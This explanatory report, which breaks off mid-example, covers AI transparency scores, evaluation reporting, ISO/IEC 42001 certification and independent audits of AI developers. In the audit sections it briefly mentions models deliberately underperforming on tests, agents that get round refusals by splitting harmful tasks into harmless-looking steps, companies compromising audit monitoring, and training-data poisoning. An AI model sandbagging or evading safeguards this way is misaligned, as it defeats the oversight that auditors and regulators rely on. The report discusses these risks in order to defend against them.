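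Companies earn points for disclosing information, regardless of how well they behave. One indicator covers how a company pays the people who produce its training data, and a company that disclosed very low wages would earn the point. Companies can also earn a point by explaining that they lack a piece of information and naming the supplier that holds it.

The average in 2025 was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, and xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Scores were among the lowest for information about training data, computing power and how people use the models. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their model's capabilities, but only four published tests of its risks at release. None disclosed how far the training data overlapped with the test questions. A model trained on the test questions will look more capable than it is.

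| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | not scored | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | not scored | 56 | 72 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | not scored | 55 | 18 |

The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 before it fell. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also describes a decline in transparency in 2025. The size of the fall is unreliable, though, because only nine indicators stayed the same between 2024 and 2025, and the team deliberately made several of the others stricter. The mix of companies changed too. Reports that the team compiled scored about half as much as those that companies wrote themselves, and Anthropic and Mistral switched from writing their own reports to having the team compile them.

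Still, some of the decline is real. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 and gave no answer in 2025. AI21 Labs, one of the top three, stopped disclosing the size of its training data. The number of companies willing to submit a report fell from 14 to 7.

Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored more than twice as high on average as those that sell to both businesses and consumers, and the top three (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) all belong to the first group. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask harder questions because they take on some of the model's risk. This explanation is only plausible, since the first group has just four companies and one of them, Amazon, scored 39.

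### Reporting test results

A model's published test score can be nearly useless if readers don't know how the developer obtained it. The same model can score higher or lower on the same test depending on how the instructions are worded or whether the prompt includes worked examples. Dhar and colleagues propose EvalCards, a short standard format for reporting these details. An EvalCard lists the types of input and the languages that the developer tested. It has a row for each ability, with the benchmark, the scoring rule, the result and how the developer prompted the model. It reports safety tests in the same way, and a separate block names any outside evaluator and links to its report.

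Dhar and colleagues tried to fill in cards for three models from public documents. For OLMo 2, an open model with unusually full documentation, they found safety performance reported only as an average of 80.6 over six datasets, which could hide a bad result on any one of them. Alibaba said in its release post that Qwen3-4B was trained in 119 languages but didn't make clear which ones had been tested. Dhar and colleagues traced 63 by going through the benchmarks. In its release post for Gemini Flash 2.0, Google mentioned a review by an internal safety committee but gave no concrete findings. The sample is only three models, all of them small or older.

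*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a separate project despite the name, is a much larger survey with similar findings. It collected more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. Where both developers and outside parties had reported results, developers supplied none of these settings and outside parties supplied 16.6%.

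For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs in the survey, only one organisation had reported a result. Where several had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the survey's 5% threshold about half the time. Different test settings may explain much of this disagreement, but readers can't check that without knowing the settings.

EvalCards also proposes a procedure for challenging developers' published claims, which comes closer to accountability in Bovens's sense. Developers would name a team to answer challenges, publish the criteria and deadlines for its decisions, and correct the record or test again if a challenger is right. Dhar and colleagues found no such procedure for any of the three models. They acknowledge that their format still needs testing with the people who would write and read the cards.

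### Trade secrets, security and length

Google has given the fullest explanation of why it withholds information. In its submission to the Transparency Index, it argued that disclosing the amount of computation used in training, combined with the parameter count, the architecture and a summary of the data, would help competitors work out its methods. It also said that hostile actors could use the same details for reverse engineering, and that information about training data could help someone poison it by planting harmful material where a developer will collect it. Anthropic answered 27 of the 100 indicators with a standard sentence about protecting competitive advantage and intellectual property.

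The disclosures of other companies, usually cited in reply, don't show that Google could disclose as much without losing anything. IBM earned all 34 points for disclosing what goes into a model, and even published a cost of about $10 million for its Granite 3 8B model. But that model was small and cheap by frontier standards, and a rival would gain less from copying it. Developers disclose the least about computing power for the models that probably used the most, as one would expect if the secrets were valuable.

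Trade secrecy is a fair reason to withhold a model's architecture, but a poor one to withhold whether anyone tested the model's risks before release or how often the developer enforces its own rules on misuse. Wan and colleagues suggest that developers withhold some information for other reasons, including copyright lawsuits over training data and the fear that publishing risks will invite claims for damages. Developers can also give sensitive details to a regulator or an auditor in confidence. The EU's AI Act partly follows this approach. It requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data but requires little other public disclosure.

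Whether disclosure weakens security depends largely on its level of detail. Eight of the 13 companies, including Anthropic and Google, earned the point for describing their protections against model theft in enough detail. Wan and colleagues take this as evidence that disclosure at that level does little or no harm to security. That seems right for general descriptions of safeguards, but it does not settle the argument about data poisoning, where a list of data sources may be enough to help an attacker.

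Documentation can also be too long. The card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has 319 pages, and in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a blogger who reviews these cards as they appear admits to skipping parts of it. An employer's purchasing department is unlikely to read more of it. Partnership on AI likewise warns that unnecessary detail can obscure what matters.

Cutting the detail would make the claims harder to check, so publishing in layers is more promising. Anthropic's launch announcement for the two models does this on one point, misaligned behaviour. It describes the level as "low" and similar to that of an earlier model, then refers readers to the section of the card with the assessment. A sceptical reader couldn't evaluate "low" on its own, but can start checking it from that section.

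Software can also do some of the reading. For the six companies that submitted no report, Wan and colleagues had an AI agent search the same kinds of public sources as their own staff. On average, the agent found information the staff had missed on 13 indicators per company and missed information the staff had found on eight. Experts still had to remove irrelevant results, but the agent used a 2025 model, and newer models may do better.

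### Making a vague statement checkable

Suppose the vendor of the hiring screener publishes this sentence: "We regularly test our tool for bias and take appropriate action." No reader could ever show it to be false. With invented figures, a checkable version might read:

> In March 2026 we ran version 4.2 on 4,000 past applications for warehouse jobs, half from people over 55 and half from people under 40. The tool passed 31% of the older group and 42% of the younger group, a ratio of 0.74. Our policy requires at least 0.80, so our head of product safety blocked the release. Version 4.3 passed 36% and 43%, a ratio of 0.84, and went on sale on 2 May. No outside body has checked these results. The test procedure is on our website so that customers can repeat it on their own applicants. We answer challenges within 30 days.

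The new wording specifies the harm, the product version, the measure, the threshold and the person who could stop the release. It separates what the vendor has done from what it only intends to do, and discloses that nobody outside the company has checked. A competitor would learn almost nothing from it about how the model works, so trade secrecy is a weak excuse for preferring the first sentence.

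It also lets a reader disagree. With 2,000 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.78 to 0.90, so the vendor has not shown that version 4.3 meets its own threshold. If the pass rates held, showing this would require nearly 6,000 applicants in each group. A careful customer would also ask whether the vendor tested version 4.3 on fresh applications. If the vendor adjusted the tool until it scored better on the original 4,000, the 0.84 is too high. The vendor could also have made the numbers up. A customer might discover this by repeating the test, but a rejected applicant could not.

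## Internal assessments and certification of a company's procedures

A company's bias figures are easier to believe if someone has checked how the company produced them. Most industry proposals assign this check first to the company's own staff. Some then add an outside certifier, who inspects the company's procedures but usually doesn't test the product.

### The technology industry's framework

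ITI published its AI Accountability Framework in July 2024. Burgan lists its seven "baseline" practices. Developers and deployers should:

- assess risks and impacts early and throughout development;
- test frontier models for vulnerabilities before release;
- share documentation with other companies in the supply chain;
- tell end-users when they are dealing with AI and roughly how it works;
- use accurate, relevant and secure training data;
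- build in security from the start;
- appoint AI risk officers and train staff.

ITI presents these as practices companies already follow, so the framework would require little change from ITI's more careful members. It could still help a small vendor that has never done an assessment.

ITI also introduced the concept of "auditability", meaning that an organisation keeps documentation of its risk assessments. Researchers usually mean more by the word. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) adopts a definition under which interested third parties can "probe, understand, and review the algorithm's behavior". In ITI's sense, the hiring screener's vendor is auditable if it keeps complete records of its assessments, even if no outsider ever reads them. The records are still worth keeping, because a court or regulator investigating two years after a complaint would otherwise have nothing to examine.

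ITI's November 2025 paper on AI agents takes a similar approach. Dille reported for MeriTalk that ITI wants policymakers to consider how existing frameworks apply to agents and to promote industry-backed open standards. The recommendations Dille reported are for governments and add no duties for companies. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from another industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), addresses the division of responsibility between companies.

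### A compliance programme for AI

The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), a think tank that the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth runs with support from corporate members, offers a fuller model in *Building Accountable AI Programs* (2024). The paper adapts a scheme that companies already use to comply with privacy law. The model has seven elements: leadership and oversight, risk assessment, policies and procedures, transparency, training, monitoring and verification, and response and enforcement. CIPL drew the details from interviews with 20 organisations, including Google, IBM, Mastercard, Meta and Microsoft.

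A risk assessment in this model runs roughly as follows:

1. The team decides whether the tool counts as AI under the company's definition.
2. It writes down the intended use and the problem the tool is meant to solve.
3. It sorts the use into a risk level, such as high, limited or low.
4. It estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be, taking account of planned safeguards.
5. It weighs the remaining risks against the benefits.
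6. If the risk is still high, it refers the case to an internal oversight body, which can approve the use, end it, or suspend it until the team adds more safeguards.

Many of the companies organise the work into "three lines of defence". The team that works with the tool assesses it, a central AI governance team monitors whether these teams follow the rules, and the internal audit department checks both.

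In one of CIPL's cases, which closely resembles the hiring screener, a company's human resources department filters résumés with an AI tool. The department carries out the first risk assessment itself and checks whether the tool picks the résumés that a human team would have picked. This check can miss biases that the tool shares with the recruiters. If the recruiters have always favoured younger applicants, the tool can pass by doing the same.

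The referral step is also weak, because the oversight body may hear about a case only if the product team concludes that its own safeguards are inadequate. That conclusion depends on estimates of likelihood and severity, and Murphy and Matthews argue that industry assessments rely heavily on subjective judgement (*Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, 2026). One technology company in CIPL's study avoids relying on referrals by having a central team review every AI product before launch.

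Internal review can lead a company to change a product. CIPL describes a company developing virtual backgrounds for video calls that found the feature worked badly with certain hair textures and styles, and delayed the release until it had retrained the model on more representative data. But CIPL doesn't name the company, and delaying a cosmetic feature probably costs much less than withdrawing a product customers have already bought.

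Most of the companies chose to start with an internal oversight body. They told CIPL that employees know the business, the company keeps more control, and people can speak frankly without exposing trade secrets to outsiders. An engineer is more likely to write "this fails for older applicants" in a memo that competitors and journalists won't see. An internal body that can stop a product also has more power than most outside researchers. But its members work for the company whose product they are judging, and a rejected applicant can't question them.

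CIPL's evidence is not enough to determine whether these programmes reduce harm. CIPL chose organisations that had already shown commitment, and one of its stated aims was to demonstrate that such frameworks are effective. It also acknowledges that there is little agreement on how to measure a programme's success.

### Partnership on AI's draft

Partnership on AI published its draft Corporate AI Risk Assessment Framework in May 2026. The draft covers what to assess, whereas CIPL mainly describes how to run an assessment. Partnership on AI's *Moving from Theory to Action in AI Risk Management* explains that the framework applies to a whole company, including its suppliers and customers, rather than a single system. The framework is intended for boards, senior executives and the investors who question them. A supermarket chain using it would assess its job screener along with every other use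 of AI by the business and its suppliers.

In its companion recommendations on disclosure, Partnership on AI asks whether the board receives and approves the risk assessment. It also suggests judging the severity of a harm by how many people it affects, how grave it is, and whether anyone can restore those people to their earlier position. The last criterion adds to CIPL's grid of likelihood and severity by accounting for harm that can't be undone. For example, an employer that discovers age bias after two years can't give the rejected applicants that time back.

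Companies are also supposed to report what affected people told them and how it changed their plans, but Partnership on AI's *Disclosure of AI-related impacts, risks, and opportunities* (2025) found that only 10% of the companies it examined described concerns or views that stakeholders had raised. The framework is voluntary, and Partnership on AI is still asking companies whether it works in practice.

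### Impact assessments that can stop a deployment

Industry and rights groups both support "impact assessments", but they mean different things by the term. The Future of Privacy Forum's *AI Governance Behind the Scenes* (2024) uses the term for evaluations that organisations perform to identify and address risks from their AI systems. BSA values such assessments largely because they produce documentation. Rights groups want outsiders to take part in the assessments, and they want the results to have consequences.

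| | Company assessment, as in CIPL's model | Assessment that rights groups ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Staff, sometimes with outside advisers | Staff and people the system could affect |
| Who sees the result | Managers, and regulators if they ask | The public, or at least a government agency |
| What a bad result does | The company's own body may stop the use | The company must fix the problem or not deploy |

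Affected people may know things that the vendor's staff don't. An older warehouse worker might point out that people over 55 often leave their graduation year off an application, which the tool could be treating as a missing qualification. The right people are hard to find because applicants seldom know that software will score them, so a trade union or an age-discrimination charity would probably have to speak for them. Staff may also write an assessment more defensively if they expect the public to read it.

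The last row of the table matters most. The oversight body CIPL describes can end a project, but the company that created it can overrule it. Data & Society's proposal to NTIA would give a government agency the power to make developers address harms.

Legislators have adopted only parts of what rights groups want. In their 2021 statement, European civil society groups asked that every deployer of a high-risk system carry out and publish a fundamental rights impact assessment. The EU's AI Act requires one only from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and certain lenders and insurers. These deployers must notify a regulator of the results, but the act doesn't require them to consult affected people. An ordinary private employer doesn't have to do an assessment, even though the act lists hiring as high-risk.

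The companies in CIPL's study assess particular uses of AI, not the technology itself. The Alignment Research Center, a safety group that studied dangerous capabilities in AI models, considered it insufficient to test a system only under the terms of its intended deployment, according to comments that NTIA quotes. It also wanted evaluators to attack and fine-tune the model. Assessing only the intended use makes sense for a hiring screener, which has a single use, but for the coding agent it would miss what a hostile user could make the underlying model do.

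### How a company gets an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

A company that wants outside confirmation of its procedures can seek certification under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard that two international bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines through which an organisation directs its work on AI. For the screener's vendor, the procedure would look like this:

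1. **Scope.** The vendor decides which products and departments the certificate will cover.
2. **Setting up the system.** Management adopts an AI policy and gives people responsibilities. Staff assess risks to the company and impacts on people. They then choose safeguards, compare them with a list in the standard, and justify any they leave out.
3. **Internal check.** The vendor audits itself, and senior managers review the results.
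4. **Choosing a certifier.** An accredited certifier is one that a recognised accreditation body has judged competent and impartial.
5. **First audit stage.** The certifier reads the documents and decides whether the vendor is ready.
6. **Second audit stage.** Auditors interview staff and sample records to see whether the vendor follows its own procedures. They might ask for the March bias test and the record of the blocked release.
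7. **Decision.** The vendor corrects any serious failures. Someone at the certifier who wasn't on the audit team then decides whether to issue the certificate.
8. **Surveillance and renewal.** The certifier returns every year to check part of the system, and the vendor needs a fuller audit to renew.

The certificate typically lasts three years, according to AI CERTs, a company that sells AI training.

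ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the certifiers. It adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for bodies that certify any kind of management system. According to IEC (2025), the new standard is meant to help certifiers demonstrate "competence, consistency and reliability". BSI, a standards publisher that also sells certification, argues in *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) that certifiers' staff should meet specific criteria because the market is new.

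Some large companies obtained certificates before these requirements existed. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced its certification in November 2024, eight months before the requirements. The certificate covered four services: Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe. A year later AWS completed its first surveillance audit with no findings.

### What the certificate shows

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that the certifier judged the company's AI management system, within the stated scope, to meet the standard at the time of the audit. A customer can infer that the company has named people responsible for AI risks, keeps records, and has a routine for correcting mistakes. Auditors work from samples, so the certificate doesn't show that staff followed the routine every time.

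Certifying a company's procedures doesn't show that any of its AI systems is accurate, fair or safe. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) explains why by distinguishing controls from tests. Controls are organisational safeguards, such as documentation and clear responsibilities, while tests measure what a system does under specified conditions. For example, the paper draws on ISO/IEC 42001 for a check that a company has defined and documented its oversight of AI deployment, which is a control, whereas attacking a system to find its vulnerabilities is a test. The paper treats the two as complementary because controls make it possible to trace who did what and tests provide evidence of how the system behaves.

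ISO/IEC 42001 does not set numerical thresholds such as the vendor's 0.80 for age bias. If the vendor had chosen 0.60, documented its reasons and followed its procedure, an auditor might have questioned the choice but could still have found that the management system met the standard. Similarly, a customer cannot learn from AWS's clean surveillance audit how often its speech-to-text service, Transcribe, makes errors on speech in a particular accent.

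An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate also doesn't prove that a company complies with the law. Buscemi and colleagues note that the standard doesn't specify how to verify the requirements of the EU's AI Act. European committees were still writing separate standards for that purpose when the study was published. Under the act, a company that sells a hiring tool can check its own compliance without an outside assessor.

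### Certifying a product

Other schemes assess a particular product. BBB National Programs, a self-regulation organisation, published principles for AI in recruiting and hiring in June 2023, along with protocols for independent certification against them. These are more relevant to what an employer buying the screener needs to know than a general standard for managing AI is.

IEEE's CertifAIEd programme assesses individual systems against criteria for transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. IEEE also uses the name for a credential that people can earn, and CIPL lists it among training courses for staff. A buyer who sees the name in a sales brochure should therefore ask whether it refers to the product or to one of the vendor's employees.

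AIUC-1, which the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in 2025, is a certification standard for AI agents. It combines a review of the applicant's safeguards with technical tests of the agent, such as attempts to make it leak data or take actions it shouldn't. The certificate lasts a year, and testers repeat the technical tests at least every quarter. AIUC also arranges insurance for agents, so it has a financial reason to care whether the tests predict failures.

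A customer would learn much more about the coding agent's behaviour from AIUC-1 than from ISO/IEC 42001. But the result applies only to the version and attacks tested, and the developer may change the model the following week. Quarterly testing reduces this problem but does not eliminate it. A product certificate also gives little information about what a company does when something goes wrong with its other products.

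A few researchers are trying to examine procedures and results together. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) proposes a scoring guide for rating both how an organisation built a system and how good the resulting system is. According to the paper, few existing methods cover both, and few have evidence that they are usable or effective.

### Uptake and quality

Interest in ISO/IEC 42001 is growing, but reliable numbers are hard to find. AI CERTs lists AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Anthropic and the security company Darktrace among the certified, and reports that certifiers have more work than they can easily handle. It sells AI credentials, so it has an interest in reporting high demand. Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), a certifier's summary of ISO's annual count, gives figures for 16 standards but leaves out ISO/IEC 42001, although AWS was already certified by then. It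 reports 96,709 certificates for ISO/IEC 27001, the equivalent standard for information security, and includes an oil and gas standard with only 26. EVS's *ISO/IEC 42001*, a guide from Estonia's standards body, reports that a fifth of EU enterprises used AI in 2025, so potential demand is large.

Evidence on quality is even more limited. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of harms at certified and uncertified companies. Such a comparison would be hard to interpret, because careful companies are probably more likely to apply for certification.

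Customers have started to rely on the certificates. AI CERTs reports that cloud customers ask for them when taking on a new supplier, and companies told CIPL that certification could shorten their checks on vendors. Customers can reasonably use a certificate to judge whether a vendor is organised, but it does not replace an employer's own bias test.

### Who writes the standards

ISO's members are national standards bodies, which send experts to the committees that draft each standard. Drafting can take years of meetings, and the experts' employers usually pay for their time. A rights group with five employees generally can't spare staff for this work, as a large technology company can. Civil society groups object that the companies under examination therefore have the most say over what examiners look for. ISO (2025) also charges 159 Swiss francs for a copy of ISO/IEC 42006, so a rejected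 applicant would have to pay to find out what rules the vendor's certifier follows.

The objection is strongest in Europe, where a company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the matching parts of the AI Act. The committees that write the standards may then have to decide how much bias is acceptable, or how much human oversight is enough. Rights groups see these as political questions for elected legislators.

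Standards bodies reply that their process is open. Experts from any background can apply to take part through their national standards body, drafts go out for public comment, and committees must seek consensus. Standards bodies can also argue that people who have never built an AI system would struggle to write requirements that engineers can follow. EU law requires European standards bodies to make it easier for consumer, worker and environmental groups to participate, and the EU funds some of these groups. Such groups can attend meetings and comment on drafts, but national bodies cast the deciding votes.

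This reply addresses access better than influence, and more funding would help with only part of the problem. With enough experts on the committee, rights groups could press for ISO/IEC 42001 to require consultation with applicants or a minimum standard for bias. But the committee works by consensus, so sustained opposition from companies could still keep both requirements out.

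## Independent audits: what is examined and with what access

A certifier working to ISO/IEC 42001 checks whether a vendor of hiring-screening software follows its own procedures. An employer considering the software may want an outsider to examine the tool itself or check the vendor's claims about it. These checks go by different names, and a buyer who confuses them can pay for the wrong one.

### Evaluation, verification, audit and assurance

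*Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), written for the digital rights organisation Center for Democracy & Technology, surveyed approaches to checking AI systems and found that people use the main terms interchangeably. A company that asks for "red teaming" without stating its purpose, for example, could easily get the wrong kind of test. Discovering harms that nobody has thought of requires a wide range of testers who are free to choose their own methods. If the company wants to know whether one particular safeguard works, it may do better with a few specialists and a fixed protocol.

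Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, offer definitions that separate the terms fairly well:

- An evaluation measures or analyses some property of a system or company, such as how often the screener passes applicants over 55.
- Verification checks whether a specific claim is true. The vendor says version 4.3 passed 36% of those applicants. Did it?
- An audit is a systematic examination, by a qualified party, of whether claims are accurate or a standard has been met. It usually involves both evaluation and verification.
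- Assurance is the confidence that the work justifies. A two-week audit and a two-year audit can reach the same conclusion and deserve very different amounts of trust.

Bogen compares assessments by their scope and their independence. Scope runs from an open-ended search for harms to a single measurement against a threshold. Independence depends on who chooses the system and the questions, and who decides whether to publish the answers. A narrow test is often best at getting a company to act, because a failure to meet a threshold is hard to dispute, but it misses problems outside what it measures.

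### The steps of an audit

Brundage and colleagues describe a process meant for frontier developers. Applied to the hiring screener, it would go roughly like this:

1. **Criteria.** The auditor writes down what counts as passing before seeing any results. The criteria could come from a law, a standard or the company's own promises. Here, the vendor has promised that its pass rate for older applicants will be at least 0.80 of the rate for younger ones.
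2. **Scope.** A contract specifies the versions, jobs and harms the auditor will examine.
3. **Access.** The vendor provides the tool, past applications and internal records, perhaps on a machine from which the auditor can't copy anything. The vendor must not be able to watch the tests, or it could tune the product to them.
4. **Testing.** The auditor repeats some of the vendor's tests, runs others of its own, and checks that customers are using the version it tested.
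5. **Draft findings.** The vendor can correct factual errors and supply missing evidence. The auditor records any objections but keeps control of the conclusion.
6. **Report.** The vendor's board receives the full report. The public gets a summary, which the auditor confirms is fair. Both state what the auditor left out and whether the vendor refused access to anything.
7. **Response.** The vendor fixes the problems or explains why it won't. The conclusion lapses when the product changes in a way that matters.

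The first step of an audit, setting the criteria, is a serious problem for frontier models. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that no generally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria exist. The last step, getting problems fixed, is weak for almost every kind of AI system, because auditors can rarely require a company to fix the problems they find. Bogen observes that nearly all the goals people set for assessments assume that the findings will somehow motivate a company to reduce the risk.

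### What each kind of access can show

An auditor's conclusions can't be stronger than the evidence it could examine. The table ranks the main kinds of access, drawing on those that Brundage and colleagues describe.

| What the auditor can use | What it can establish | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | That the product did something on a given occasion | Other versions, including ones only staff can use |
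| Private test access, with safeguards switched on and off | Whether standard tests reveal a dangerous ability, and whether safeguards block it | Abilities that take more skill or time to bring out |
| Internal documents, logs and test records | Whether the company ran the tests it reports, and whether it published only the flattering ones | Practices that differ from the paperwork |
| Interviews with staff | How people made decisions, and who could object | Anything staff don't know or agree to hide |
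| Model internals and training data | Whether a model is underperforming on purpose, and what it could do after further training | A second model that nobody mentioned |
| The whole company, including its computing records | Whether the company has run a large undisclosed training project | Tampering with the records themselves |

Black-box access lets auditors only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. White-box access also lets them inspect the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Grey-box access is anything in between.

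Deeper access to an AI system isn't always more useful. To find out whether employers' use of a hiring screener disadvantages older applicants, an auditor needs records of who applied and who passed. The model's weights don't contain those records, though they might help explain the disadvantage once someone had found it.

Outside evaluators of frontier models mostly had the lowest level of access in December 2025, the same as ordinary users, according to Brundage and colleagues. Companies worry that deeper access will leak trade secrets. One way to address this is a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer chip where an auditor can run private tests on a private model without either side seeing the other's material. The non-profit OpenMined has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

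### The case for auditing frontier developers

Brundage works at AVERI, an institute that promotes frontier auditing, and wrote the proposal with more than 40 co-authors from universities, think tanks and evaluation organisations. Some of those organisations would get more work if the proposal succeeded. Not every co-author endorsed every claim in it.

Brundage and colleagues argue that independent experts should see developers' confidential material and publish a judgement that others can rely on. Customers, investors, insurers and governments want to know whether a developer's safeguards work, and publishing more information can't fully meet that need. Some details have to stay secret, because a full description of how a developer blocks help with biological weapons would also help someone get round the block. Other details mean little to a reader without expertise. Companies that check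 their own work also have a poor record in other industries. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which followed excessive self-certification.

They expect confidential evidence to become more important. A developer may keep its most capable model for its own staff, and auditors would then learn nothing about that model by testing the public product. Models may also learn to underperform strategically on tests.

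This is a convincing case against relying on disclosure alone, but a weaker case that audits will work, since Enron and Wirecard both had auditors with privileged access to their books. Brundage and colleagues discuss both failures and put much of the blame on how auditors are paid.

The audits would cover four kinds of risk:

- deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks;
- unintended behaviour, such as an agent deleting critical files;
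- failures of information security, such as theft of a model;
- harms that develop through people's interaction with AI, such as emotional dependence or encouragement of self-harm.

Brundage and colleagues compared this list with the 300 latest entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. The list covered every case that involved frontier AI and caused very significant harm. But they would audit only developers, so an employer that only uses a screener would not face such an audit. The screener's vendor would face one only if it had significantly extended the underlying model's capabilities.

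They want auditors to examine the whole company because an auditor can assess one model correctly and still misjudge the danger. Suppose the leading developer from the earlier examples has a well-guarded public coding agent. The developer's staff may use another version with broader permissions and no filters, or the developer may loosen a filter the week after the audit. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may carry it out when an agent breaks the task into innocent-looking steps. The developer may also store the model's weights insecurely, so that a thief could get the model without any safeguards.

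Auditors would examine models and systems, computing hardware, and governance, including who makes release decisions and whether staff feel able to object. They would examine hardware because a company's computing records can reveal a training run it never announced.

### Four levels of assurance

The proposal's AI Assurance Levels (AALs) indicate how far an audit's conclusions can be trusted, not how safe the company is. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a developer's safeguards are very poor.

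AAL-1, limited assurance, is an audit of one system over a few weeks or months. The auditor tests several versions through private access, reads selected documents and interviews some key staff, but takes much of what the company says on trust. The audit would not detect intentional concealment. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Brundage and colleagues estimate the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 and recommend this level as a minimum for frontier AI. Among the first examples, they count the non-profit evaluator METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models.

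At AAL-2, moderate assurance, the auditor spends months gathering direct evidence and relies much less on the company's statements. It repeats a sample of internal tests, reads unredacted safety cases (structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough) and interviews people in safety, security, policy and product teams. It also confirms that the model it tested is the one customers get. This can expose sloppiness and cherry-picked results, but the auditor still assumes that the sampled parts are typical and that nobody is lying. The estimated cost is $1 million or more. Brundage and colleagues set AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

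AAL-3, high assurance, resembles permanent supervision. Over several years, auditors have white-box access to every model and can examine any decision, including major training runs and releases as they happen. They should detect most concealment. A company could still fool them by compromising the monitoring system, so a party that expects the company to exploit every opening wouldn't rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high.

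AAL-4, the very high assurance level, is modeled on arms control, and one suggested use is checking an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China. Several independently chosen teams would make unannounced inspections, rely on logs that reveal tampering, and take sample chips apart to check for alterations. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-4 infeasible and AAL-3 very difficult at best. They estimated that either would cost several million dollars a year.

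All these costs are rough guesses, but the top estimate for AAL-1 is 0.6% of the $100 million in yearly training costs that ARI's plan uses to identify frontier developers, so expense is a poor reason to refuse an AAL-1 audit. The lack of standards is a more serious problem. Existing laws mostly require developers to have a safety policy and specify little about what it must contain. An AAL-3 audit could therefore establish, at great expense and almost beyond doubt, that a developer had followed a weak policy.

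### The developers' own account

An August 2025 report on third-party assessments by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, describes three things outsiders can do for a developer.

Independent auditors can check the developer's work by repeating its tests or by asking whether the tests measure the right thing. A quiz about pathogens, for instance, might measure general knowledge of microbiology rather than the ability to make a weapon. Auditors can also examine how the developer reasoned from the test results to the decision to release the system.

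Outsiders can challenge the developer's testing by applying their own methods, including attacks on the safeguards. They can also supplement it when the developer lacks a specialist or enough staff for a busy period.

Many of the techniques also appear in *Frontier AI Auditing*, but the two documents differ on who is in charge. In the Forum's account, developers bring in assessors "where appropriate" and at the depth they judge useful. The assessments cover severe risks and the safeguards against them, and the Forum's report excludes wider auditing and regulatory compliance. The Forum describes these practices as ones its members use or have considered, so no member has to follow them.

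Outside experts who supplement a developer's team aren't really auditing it. A biologist who designs a test because the developer has no biologist is doing the developer's work, which may well make the model safer but doesn't give outsiders an independent conclusion. If a system card mentions "third-party assessment", readers should find out whether it was an independent audit or this kind of help.

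Confirmation is worth paying for because, as the Forum reports, repeating a test often uncovers mistakes in how the developer ran it or shows that small changes in a prompt alter the result. The Forum also gives fair reasons why exact repetition can be impossible, such as secret techniques and the randomness of models' answers. These reasons justify some limits on what an assessor can do, but not leaving those limits undisclosed.

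### A toolkit from Carnegie Mellon

The scoring guide in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* is part of a toolkit that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University designed for smaller and more ordinary systems. They use "assurance" to mean examining a system's development and results throughout its life to improve it, and reserve "audit" for a stricter check of results after release. Brundage and colleagues would probably call both audits.

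The toolkit also has a chart of who is responsible for what at each stage, interview questions for each role and a template for the report. The assessor scores each aspect of the work from "lagging" to "industry-leading", then gives the whole system one of four grades. The top grade means the system meets best practice, the next that it meets only basic expectations, and the third that it fails even those. The remaining grade is for cases where the organisation didn't provide enough access to judge, which is a good idea because it makes refusing access visible.

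The researchers tried the toolkit on two systems. The first was a large company's tool for labelling business documents, which the company had already abandoned. They interviewed four employees and learned that managers had pushed the project despite scant evidence that it was feasible, partly to show they were doing something with AI. One designer described "building something that no one was asking for." The second was a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, which was still in testing. They interviewed seven people there, including a future user of the tool who said staff had no way of learning how it affected the people it ranked.

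The trials produced useful findings but tested only half of the toolkit. The researchers didn't collect the systems' data or performance records, so they couldn't test the scoring of results. They didn't interview anyone seeking housing, and one participant doubted that housing seekers would understand the questions. Most of the six outside experts they consulted thought the procedure was sound overall, though some warned that two assessors might judge the same system differently. One expert could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to it.

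### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires employers that use a covered hiring or promotion tool to have an independent auditor examine it every year for differences by sex and by race or ethnicity. Employers must also publish a summary and notify applicants. The audit does not have to cover age, so a tool could do very well in it no matter how many older applicants it rejected.

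The audits report an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. Suppose the screener passes 200 of 400 male applicants and 132 of 300 female applicants. The impact ratio for women is 44% divided by 50%, or 0.88.

- Men: 200 ÷ 400 = 50%
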